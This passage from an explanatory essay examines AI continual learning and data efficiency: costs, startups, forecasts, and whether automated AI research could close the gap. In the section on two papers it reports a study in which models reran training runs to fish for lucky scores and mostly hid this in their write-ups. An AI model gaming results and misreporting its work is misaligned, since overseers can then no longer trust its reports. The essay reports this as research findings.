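The corrections would already have fitted into the million-token window that Gemini offered in 2025. The full text record would need a window more than twelve times as long and, at Llama 3 70B's memory use per token, about 4 terabytes of memory. Epoch AI found that windows had been growing thirtyfold a year, which would close the gap in about nine months. But a longer window is only useful if customers can afford it. Google developed a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but chose not to release it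 because of the cost. Providers can save the model's processing of a text and reuse it, which makes repeated reading cheaper, but the storage also costs money.

Keeping six months of work in context is also easier than learning from it. Epoch AI notes that models can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users prefer to start again. It suggests that models use idle time to work through recent experience and draw connections, which would leave a shorter, more useful record. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory of this kind can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but the training method it proposes is an untested sketch.

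Long context is probably enough for work that consists mostly of rules and past cases, and the wholesaler could try it for $1.50 a session. The model would have the freight rule, the date for credit notes and every exception the accountant had mentioned since the spring. But the same record might also contain fifty emails from customers who paid late. An employee who had dealt with all fifty would probably have a sense of which customers to phone, while a model would have to work that out again from the emails each time it opened the file.

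## Whether companies are paying to remove the limits

AI companies pay heavily to get around models' low data efficiency. They hire experts to write examples, buy training environments, and run more reinforcement learning. Outsiders know much less about what these companies spend on making models learn from fewer examples or keep learning after release, because the large laboratories do not publish research budgets by topic.

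### What the workarounds cost

The best recent figures for expert data come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for the laboratories. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91%, or $559 million, came from companies that make large general-purpose models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

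Gross revenue presumably includes the contractors' pay, so it is a better measure of what the laboratories spend than of what Mercor keeps. Assuming laboratories pay $100 for an hour of expert work, $559 million buys about 5.6 million hours, equivalent to about 5,600 people working full time for the six months.

*Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, reports that Mercor's competitor Surge took in more than $1 billion in a year and that Scale, another competitor, took in $870 million. These figures appear to be for 2024, so adding them to Mercor's gives only a rough total. If Mercor keeps up its pace, the three companies together earn about $3 billion a year. This fits the claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the industry earns billions, but revenue would have to grow at least threefold to reach the tens of billions that Patel expects soon. Some of the money pays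 for simpler work, such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

Spending on training environments is harder to estimate. Mercor, a leading seller of expert data, is buying Deeptune, which builds these environments, according to Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*. Mercor apparently expects its customers to want practice environments too. The same article puts the whole market for AI platforms at $181.3 billion in 2026, but that total covers so many kinds of products that it is almost no help in estimating spending to remove either limit.

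The third expense is computing power. Sutskever said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that laboratories now use more of it for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was going by what people were saying on Twitter.

These costs give laboratories a reason to look for ways to train models on fewer examples. If models had needed only a tenth as many, laboratories could have saved up to $500 million at Mercor alone in six months. They would probably have saved less, because a laboratory that can teach a skill for a tenth of the price will want to teach more skills.

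### Why laboratories keep buying examples

Buying data has fairly predictable results. A laboratory that pays lawyers to write securities filings can expect its model to get better at writing them, and it can spread the cost over every later use. Nobody can say how long it would take to find a better way of learning, or whether a given research team would find one.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that if laboratories were close to a human-like learner, their current approach of training on checkable outcomes would be doomed. He was puzzled that some people expect such a learner soon and are also enthusiastic about this training. But the two views are compatible if the training pays for itself quickly. Suppose a training environment costs $1 million and the skill it teaches earns $200,000 a month. The laboratory would recover its money in five months and make a profit of $1.4 million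 within a year, even if a better learner then made the environment worthless. A laboratory that buys such environments therefore probably does not expect a human-like learner within a few months, but it could still expect one within two years.

Benchmarks also give companies more reason to buy expert examples than to build models that learn from experience. Most benchmarks start the model afresh on each question, so remembering earlier corrections would not raise its score. Training on expert examples can raise the scores that customers and investors compare. Tests that reward learning from experience, such as the one by Asawa and colleagues, are new.

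Running a separate set of weights for each customer can also be expensive. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) cites a rough calculation for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model. Chips run it efficiently only if they generate more than 2,400 pieces of text at once from the same weights. A customer who used a private copy for one request at a time might use the chips over 100 times less efficiently.

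The model's design explains how these two numbers fit together. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With a full batch, the chips read all the weights once and produce 2,400 tokens. With a single request, they read 37 billion weights to produce one token. Per token, the single request therefore reads

37 billion ÷ (671 billion ÷ 2,400) ≈ 132

times as many weights. A bank whose staff and agents send thousands of requests at once could fill a batch with its own traffic. The wholesaler could not. It would need a small add-on such as LoRA, and Patel's calculation does not apply if add-ons turn out to be enough.

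A laboratory that changed its method would also have to change much of its safety work. Patel writes that almost all current techniques for making models behave well depend on frozen weights, and that he knows of little research on keeping a model trustworthy through constant updates. Many proposals for regulating AI also depend on frozen weights, because they rely on checks between the end of training and release. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. Companies cannot yet know what rules would apply to a constantly changing model, which gives them another reason to let a competitor go first.

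Some laboratories may also plan to put off work on data efficiency. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, they intend to automate AI research and leave the problem to the automated researchers.

Lambert thinks the companies are right to build on what already works. He expects further scaling of present systems to be enough, and in a passage quoted by Transformer he calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. Building on present systems carries little risk, because longer contexts and better notes improve existing products straight away, whereas a new learning method would have to beat systems that keep improving while researchers develop it.

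The leading products have followed this course so far. In November 2026, Hornstein wrote in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. It is still unclear whether such methods will eventually match human learning. Even if the alternative works, Lambert also worries about what could go wrong if companies own AI systems that adapt to each user through rapid feedback.

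### What a company could gain

The strongest commercial reason to develop online learning may be that it would make customers reluctant to leave. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Patel argues that if a model had learned the job, leaving its provider would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one. The provider could then charge much more.

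Suppose the wholesaler's accountant has made 1,200 corrections in six months and would need five minutes to repeat each one. Switching to a new model would take 100 hours of the accountant's time, so the current provider could raise its prices by almost the cost of those hours before the firm would save money by leaving.

However, the firm could avoid most of this difficulty by keeping the corrections in a file. A rival's model could read the file or train on it, so the accountant would not have to repeat the corrections. Patel's argument is strongest for lessons that exist only in the weights, or in records that the provider controls. These might include habits the model picked up from thousands of small successes that nobody wrote down.

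A provider could also use what its model learned from one customer to improve the model for everyone. Patel expects this to help the leading company most, because its model would do the most work and the hardest work. Learning from customers would also push companies to release models sooner. Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would have missed four months of experience with customers.

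The benefit from each new customer would probably shrink as the number of customers grew. The first thousand firms to use an invoicing model might teach it most of the common exceptions, and the next thousand would mostly bring the same ones. A smaller competitor might then catch up on ordinary work, even if it stayed behind on rare cases.

Many firms will not want to share these lessons anyway. If the wholesaler has found a good way to collect late payments, it has no reason to let its competitors learn it through a model. Patel thinks laboratories may subsidise customers who allow training on their work, and may refuse to sell their best models to those who do not.

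A model that learned inside the firm's own systems and sent nothing back to the laboratory would remove the objection, but the laboratory would not get a better shared model. Customers with valuable private knowledge therefore have reason to pay for a different kind of online learning than laboratories that want to pool that knowledge. The kind that laboratories have reason to pay for could look a lot like Cursor Tab, which does not learn each firm's rules.

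Companies cannot buy some kinds of knowledge because nobody has written them down. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37%, almost the same share as a year earlier, said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings. The article attributes this partly to models that do not learn what a few experts know but have not written down. That is plausible, though the survey results could also reflect high prices, poor management or time saved on work that never earned much.

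### Companies betting on a different method

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the best-funded of the specialised companies covered here. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says it has raised $7 billion, but Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* lists rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion, which add up to $8 billion. The $5 billion round came from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026.

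Not all of this money should be counted as spending on removing the two limits. SSI has not disclosed how its system is designed or trained. Sutskever has said he is most interested in what produces reasoning, learning, understanding and generalisation, which covers both limits but also much else. In August 2026, Globes reported unconfirmed rumours that SSI was about to present a model that updates its own weights, but SSI appears not to have released one by early December.

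Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that SSI has found something. Xataka argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much unless it was reasonably sure the work was leading somewhere. But SSI, which has no product, expects the money to let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), so much of the investment may return to Nvidia as chip sales. Nvidia has also backed two of the smaller companies below, so it stands to profit from several approaches.

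One of them is Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. Its founders are Stanford professors Carlos Guestrin and Yejin Choi, who had warned in January that earlier safety tests might not apply to a model that keeps learning. Noeri's system studies a company's data and ways of working, then adjusts the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step. It retrains the models only "where it pays off". A person has to approve every change, which partly addresses Choi's warning. But a reviewer can check a new instruction much more easily than a change to billions of weights.

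Guestrin worked on SDPO, the variant of self-distillation that uses feedback, so Noeri has a connection to research on learning from corrections. But the company has not published independent comparisons, its revenue or its number of paying customers, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Choi says that a small system that had learned to call on other models and tools outperformed GPT-5 on one research group's tasks in microbiology and immunology. This is encouraging for specialised work, but the result covers only one group's tasks, and the founders did the comparison.

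Trajectory, an 18-person company, has raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*. Its customers connect an open model to their own software, collect feedback on the model's work, and retrain it on Trajectory's platform. Experts such as lawyers and doctors can set the standards for a good answer. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Rogo, which makes AI for financial analysts, already use the platform.

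This changes the weights after release, so it comes closer to what the wholesaler needs than a notes file does. But it isn't clear that this makes the model learn from fewer examples. A company like Harvey can collect feedback from many lawyers, whereas the wholesaler has one accountant. Trajectory competes with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a similar service called Tinker, so there is clearly a market for helping firms that have plenty of data adapt models.

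Devotion AI Labs, which announced its founding team in December, does not retrain the main model. Its own smaller models learn how an organisation works and use this to improve each prompt before it reaches the main model. Mark Girolami, its chief scientist, told Tech.eu that AI systems fail to learn from experience mainly because of how companies design and deploy them, and not necessarily because of a fundamental limitation of the models. If he is right, a firm could get much of the benefit of online learning while the leading models stay frozen.

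| Company | What it plans to change | Money raised | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Not disclosed | $7 or 8 billion | No product |
| Noeri | Instructions, tools and sometimes weights | $110 million | The founders' own research and one comparison |
| Trajectory | Weights of open models, using customers' feedback | $45 million in its latest round | Named customers and the company's own claims |
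| Devotion AI Labs | Prompts, through a separate model that keeps learning | Not disclosed | No published results yet |

Noeri and Trajectory have together raised $155 million to help models improve on the job. That is a little over a quarter of what model makers paid Mercor in six months, and the start-ups will presumably spread their spending over several years. The $155 million is a minimum for investment in this area, because other new laboratories, including Flapping Airplanes, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Adaption Labs, are also looking for better ways to learn. Google has also funded research, including Titans and HOPE, and the other large laboratories may be spending much more than the start-ups without disclosing it.

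Investors may also put a large sum into a new research company whose work has little to do with either limit. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which relays reports from the Financial Times. The company's stated aim is to speed up scientific progress with AI. That might require better learning, or only applying existing models to laboratory work.

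### How the forecasts have fared

The clearest prediction came from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer. By early December, no widely used general-purpose model was publicly known to update its weights from each customer's work. In its November announcement, Noeri still described today's models as frozen once training ends, and Tech.eu wrote in December that companies have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. Both descriptions help sell a remedy, but they match what is known about ChatGPT and Claude Code.

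If a solution means learning that survives when someone clears the context and deletes the notes, Douglas's forecast looks wrong, unless something changes in the last weeks of the year or a laboratory has solved the problem in private. He could reply that better context and notes are satisfying enough, and models did become much better in 2026 at learning within a session, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. But under that definition, almost any useful memory would count as a solution.

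Dario Amodei made a more careful claim in August 2025, when he said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date, so the lack of a product does not prove him wrong. The self-distillation experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues give his claim some support, because a model learned three skills in a row through a fairly simple method, with little forgetting. But those experiments used carefully prepared material, and much of the difficulty is in learning from ordinary users and serving the resulting model cheaply.

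Andrej Karpathy's estimate that a solution is "three or four or five" big papers away is harder to check. It also has no date, and researchers will not know which papers mattered until someone solves the problem. An admirer of *Nested Learning* might say that it is one of those papers, while Bing Liu would say that none of them has appeared yet.

Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that another age of research would begin in 2026, give or take a few years. The evidence for this is mixed. Investors have put billions into his research company, SSI, and smaller sums into others, but payments to Mercor grew rapidly at the same time, and SSI is buying far more computing power. These trends are compatible, since researchers need computing power to test ideas, but they make it hard to say what evidence would show that he was wrong.

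He also predicted that increasing the scale of models another hundredfold would make a difference without transforming what they can do. If the computation used for pretraining keeps growing fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes

ln 100 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 3.3 years

so nobody will be able to test this properly until about 2029.

In August 2026, Patel made eight predictions about what will happen once continual learning works, but he gave no date for that. He expects it to affect prices, safety and regulation, and to make AI systems more varied, because copies with different experiences would develop differently. These predictions can't be tested until continual learning works. His separate forecast, that laboratories will combine several of the proposed methods by the end of 2027, will be much easier to check.

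Douglas and Amodei both work at a company that might solve the problem, so they have better information than outsiders but also a reason to sound optimistic. The only one of these forecasts with a 2026 deadline seems to have failed, but one researcher's miss is weak evidence about whether the problem will take two years or twenty.

### What money has bought before

Protein structure prediction is an encouraging precedent. Biologists had wanted for decades to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind largely solved this problem for single proteins with AlphaFold 2 in 2020, ten years after its founding and six years after Google bought it. For most of that time, DeepMind had produced impressive research but few models of much practical use, so it needed an owner willing to wait.

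DeepMind also had a public archive of known structures to train on, built by biologists, and a regular competition that measured progress by testing predictions against unpublished structures. Research on learning from experience has nothing as good. No archive records employees' first six months at work and what each correction taught them, and researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

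Vicarious and Numenta are less encouraging examples. Both start-ups used the brain as a guide to building machines that learn, but after more than a decade neither had turned its research into a widely successful AI product. Their investors were patient too, so patient funding does not guarantee success. Three companies are too few to show how often such investments succeed, and people remember AlphaFold partly because it worked.

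Investment can also produce a working product without solving the research problem. Waymo now runs cars without drivers, but nobody has built a general learner that could pass a driving test after 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. Waymo's passengers have no reason to care how much data the car needed. Companies may likewise pay for enough examples that models handle nearly all ordinary invoices reliably, while the wholesaler's freight rule stays in a notes file.

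## Whether automated AI research could close the gap

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, defends the idea of leaving data efficiency to automated researchers. Its argument has four premises:

1. AI systems become as good as people at AI research, using today's data-hungry methods.
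2. They then search for data-efficient ways of learning, testing them on digital tasks inside a data centre.
3. A learning method found this way also works on real jobs, even though trained models often do badly outside what they trained on.
4. Companies can gather the real-world data that such a learner needs within months.

If all four are true, a model could eventually learn the wholesaler's rules from about as many corrections as a new employee needs. Forethought calls the search for better methods a *software intelligence explosion*, because each generation of AI researchers would build a better one while the number of chips stayed about the same.

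### Training a model to do research

AI systems could match human researchers without learning as efficiently as people do. Forethought's test is whether a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A laboratory can run many fast copies of a model that has read millions of pages about machine learning, which could make up for slow learning. But Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay the point at which AI systems match human researchers. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but very little data that shows research taste, meaning a sense of which experiments are worth running.

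Patel and Greenblatt discussed in *Ryan Greenblatt* whether practice could supply that taste. Greenblatt argued that AI research suits reinforcement learning because much of it consists of small tasks that a program can check. For example, a laboratory could reward a model for training a network the size of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The model can measure how close it is to its target, which someone working on a mathematical proof often can't do. He added that improvements in machine learning usually compound. Ten changes that each made training 7% faster would together nearly double its speed.

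Data efficiency seems well suited to automated research. A laboratory could give a model 200 million tokens of text and reward it for training the network that best predicts new text, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues did by hand. For online learning, Patel imagined asking a model to build a game-playing program that keeps improving at the same game. Learning on the job is harder to check. A laboratory could replay a year of recorded corrections in an afternoon to see whether the model retains the freight rule, but the recording would not show how the accountant would have reacted to different invoices.

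Patel doubted that small tests would lead to ideas like scaling laws, which required a long investigation before they improved any model. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics. He said anyone can explain scaling laws quickly, and that the hard part of most breakthroughs is getting many small details right. He thinks reinforcement learning on written reasoning could have produced interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3, if someone had scaled it up and tuned it well.

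Patel then asked why the many researchers working on reasoning in 2022 had not managed this until they had far more computing power. Greenblatt blamed bugs and poor settings, which matter less when computing power is plentiful. If he is right, careful automated researchers could make the same progress with less computing power, though they might still need a lot of it.

If known methods are nearly enough, as the LessWrong essay on children's sensory data claims, stacking small gains could close much of the data gap. But if Byrnes is right that the brain runs a different kind of algorithm, early versions of that algorithm might do worse than today's networks, and a model rewarded for quick gains would discard them. It could discard Gwern's proposed training run for the same reason.

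Greenblatt thinks decisions about very large training runs are the hardest part to check, because a laboratory gets only a few tries. He suggests training smaller models to allow more tries. He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. He says today's models can match mediocre researchers, but that such researchers don't help much.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own count, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. However, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

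A November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rise may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

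According to the same article, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named.

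Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing that code has become the bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code took half of researchers' time and became ten times faster, research would be only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, research would be only twice as fast.

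Anthropic has also measured something closer to research taste: how often a model chooses a better next step in a research session than the human did. According to gentic.news's summary of the figures, the best model did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, picking the next step is easier than deciding which project to start.

None of these figures measures how much faster research is producing discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public discoveries up to August. It found a sharp acceleration for security vulnerabilities and some for mathematics, but no dramatic acceleration for optimisations, the category closest to better training methods. Laboratories may also have made undisclosed discoveries.

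### Two papers and one training method

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how a model for tables of data can detect that new data differs from what it has seen. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

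They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

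AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use such reviews as a reward for training better researchers, which would support Greenblatt's view that research can be checked. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' own reviewer would have recognised a good one.

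Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude. Stronger models have since come out.

A later test is more relevant to data efficiency. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a form of self-distillation that learns from feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Fable 5 achieved none of SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved at most 15% of it after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods.

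Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and they mostly hid this in their write-ups. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a problem for training on checkable research because a model can learn to improve the score without improving the method. Laboratories can reduce the problem by repeating the final test with new random settings, though this takes more computing power.

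Even GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest and whose training data probably described SDPO, fell short of the original result. So agents struggled both to come up with ideas and to carry them out, although Owen and Bye say models have improved greatly within a year.

Research by AI agents also tends to stay close to existing ideas. Agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Two AI judges scored a sample of these studies higher than comparable human papers for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, compared with 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05, compared with 7.45). People chose the general directions, and the agents often tested small variations on familiar ideas. AI judges may favour the way AI systems write, so the lower score for novelty is stronger evidence than the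 higher score for rigour.

Nobody appears to have published an AI-invented method that matches the 3.75-fold reduction Kim and colleagues achieved in the data a language model needs. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. The project measured speed, though a faster run may also need less text.

### New methods without textbooks

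Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If automated AI researchers invented a much better kind of network, there would be at most a few papers about it at first. Because models learn slowly, those papers would not teach them to use it well. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax", and expects that automated researchers could fall back below human level after their first important discoveries.

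A laboratory could have its models write thousands of explanations and practice tasks about each new method. This would add to the computing power that research needs today, and models often learn less from model-written text than from human writing.

Training data also becomes harder to improve once it is as good as the best human work. Until then, laboratories can filter existing text or pay experts to show how they do a task. After that, a model would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and points out that experts already write tasks that they could not solve but whose solutions they can check.

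Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress without stopping its acceleration. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the obstacles made each step take 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second a month and a half, so the second would still be four times as fast.

That conclusion depends on the delay being about the same at each step. Suppose T₁ and T₂ are the times the two steps would take without obstacles, and c₁ and c₂ are the factors by which the obstacles lengthen them. Progress accelerates only if

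c₂ × T₂ < c₁ × T₁

If the two steps would have taken 4 months and 1 month, as Forethought has it, c₂ would have to be more than four times c₁ to prevent acceleration. But if they would have taken 4 and 3.5 months, a c₁ of 1.5 and a c₂ of 1.8 would be enough, because the first step would then take 6 months and the second 6.3. The argument is therefore reliable only if progress would otherwise have accelerated strongly.

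The delay could plausibly grow, because a second new method might build on the first, and the models would then lack human writing about both. Forethought replies that the delay disappears once models can learn new concepts from little text. But this assumes that the research has already achieved much of the data efficiency it is meant to produce.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised a similar objection. Researchers keep their taste up to date by learning from each new result, so the commenter thinks an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. That would help at first, but by Amdahl's law those people would also limit the speed of the whole process.

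Forethought says limited computing power is another possible obstacle. Many improvements in training work better at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, but in a software explosion the supply of chips hardly grows. Forecasters often use a number, r, for how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought says that holding computation constant might halve r, so an estimate of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. It accepts that this could prevent the explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power, not data. Either shortage could delay a more data-efficient model.

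### From digital tasks to real jobs

AlphaZero's learning method works for both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess can't play Go. Developers designed the Transformer for text, but it has since worked for images, sound and robot control. Forethought infers that a learning method found on digital tasks would probably work on real jobs too. It adds that people can learn string theory even though evolution never selected them for it.

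These examples show that learning methods can work on very different tasks, but they are weaker evidence about data efficiency. AlphaZero could practise millions of games because the rules were fixed and a program could determine who had won. The Transformer succeeded in new fields where developers had large amounts of data. A method that needs little data may depend more on built-in expectations that suit its tasks. The players in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues relied on such expectations.

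Forethought proposes that researchers check for this by developing a method on coding and mathematics, testing it on something quite different, such as the game World of Warcraft or a government's old IT systems, and keeping only what carries over. This seems sensible as long as the final test uses fresh tasks. If researchers keep adjusting the method until it passes, they may only have fitted it to the test.

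Patel's doubts are about work such as running a business, where a laboratory could not quickly measure whether its next model had improved. Greenblatt expects models that practise in many unfamiliar environments to become good at learning on the fly, and thinks they could then pick up a job at a chip factory through something like in-context learning. As a sign of this, he says a model can spend an hour on a large codebase and understand it about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as after two years. The accountant's experience also takes years to build up.

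### Three hundred years in four months

Forethought's last step is to gather data from real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience. That may well be enough to teach the ordinary parts of the job to a learner as efficient as a person. But it would be the same four months 1,000 times over, and hardly anyone in the recordings would be dealing with the results of a decision from the year before.

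Companies with valuable private knowledge might also refuse to share such data. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a private model that only the owner can use. It admits that either deal could fail because of distrust, staff resistance or a company holding out for a better price. Even so, it guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

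For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects AI to shadow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would. At the wholesaler, it would shadow the accountant. Even a model that learned each rule after hearing it once would have to wait for the rule to come up, and some exceptions may arise only when the firm closes its books at the end of the year.
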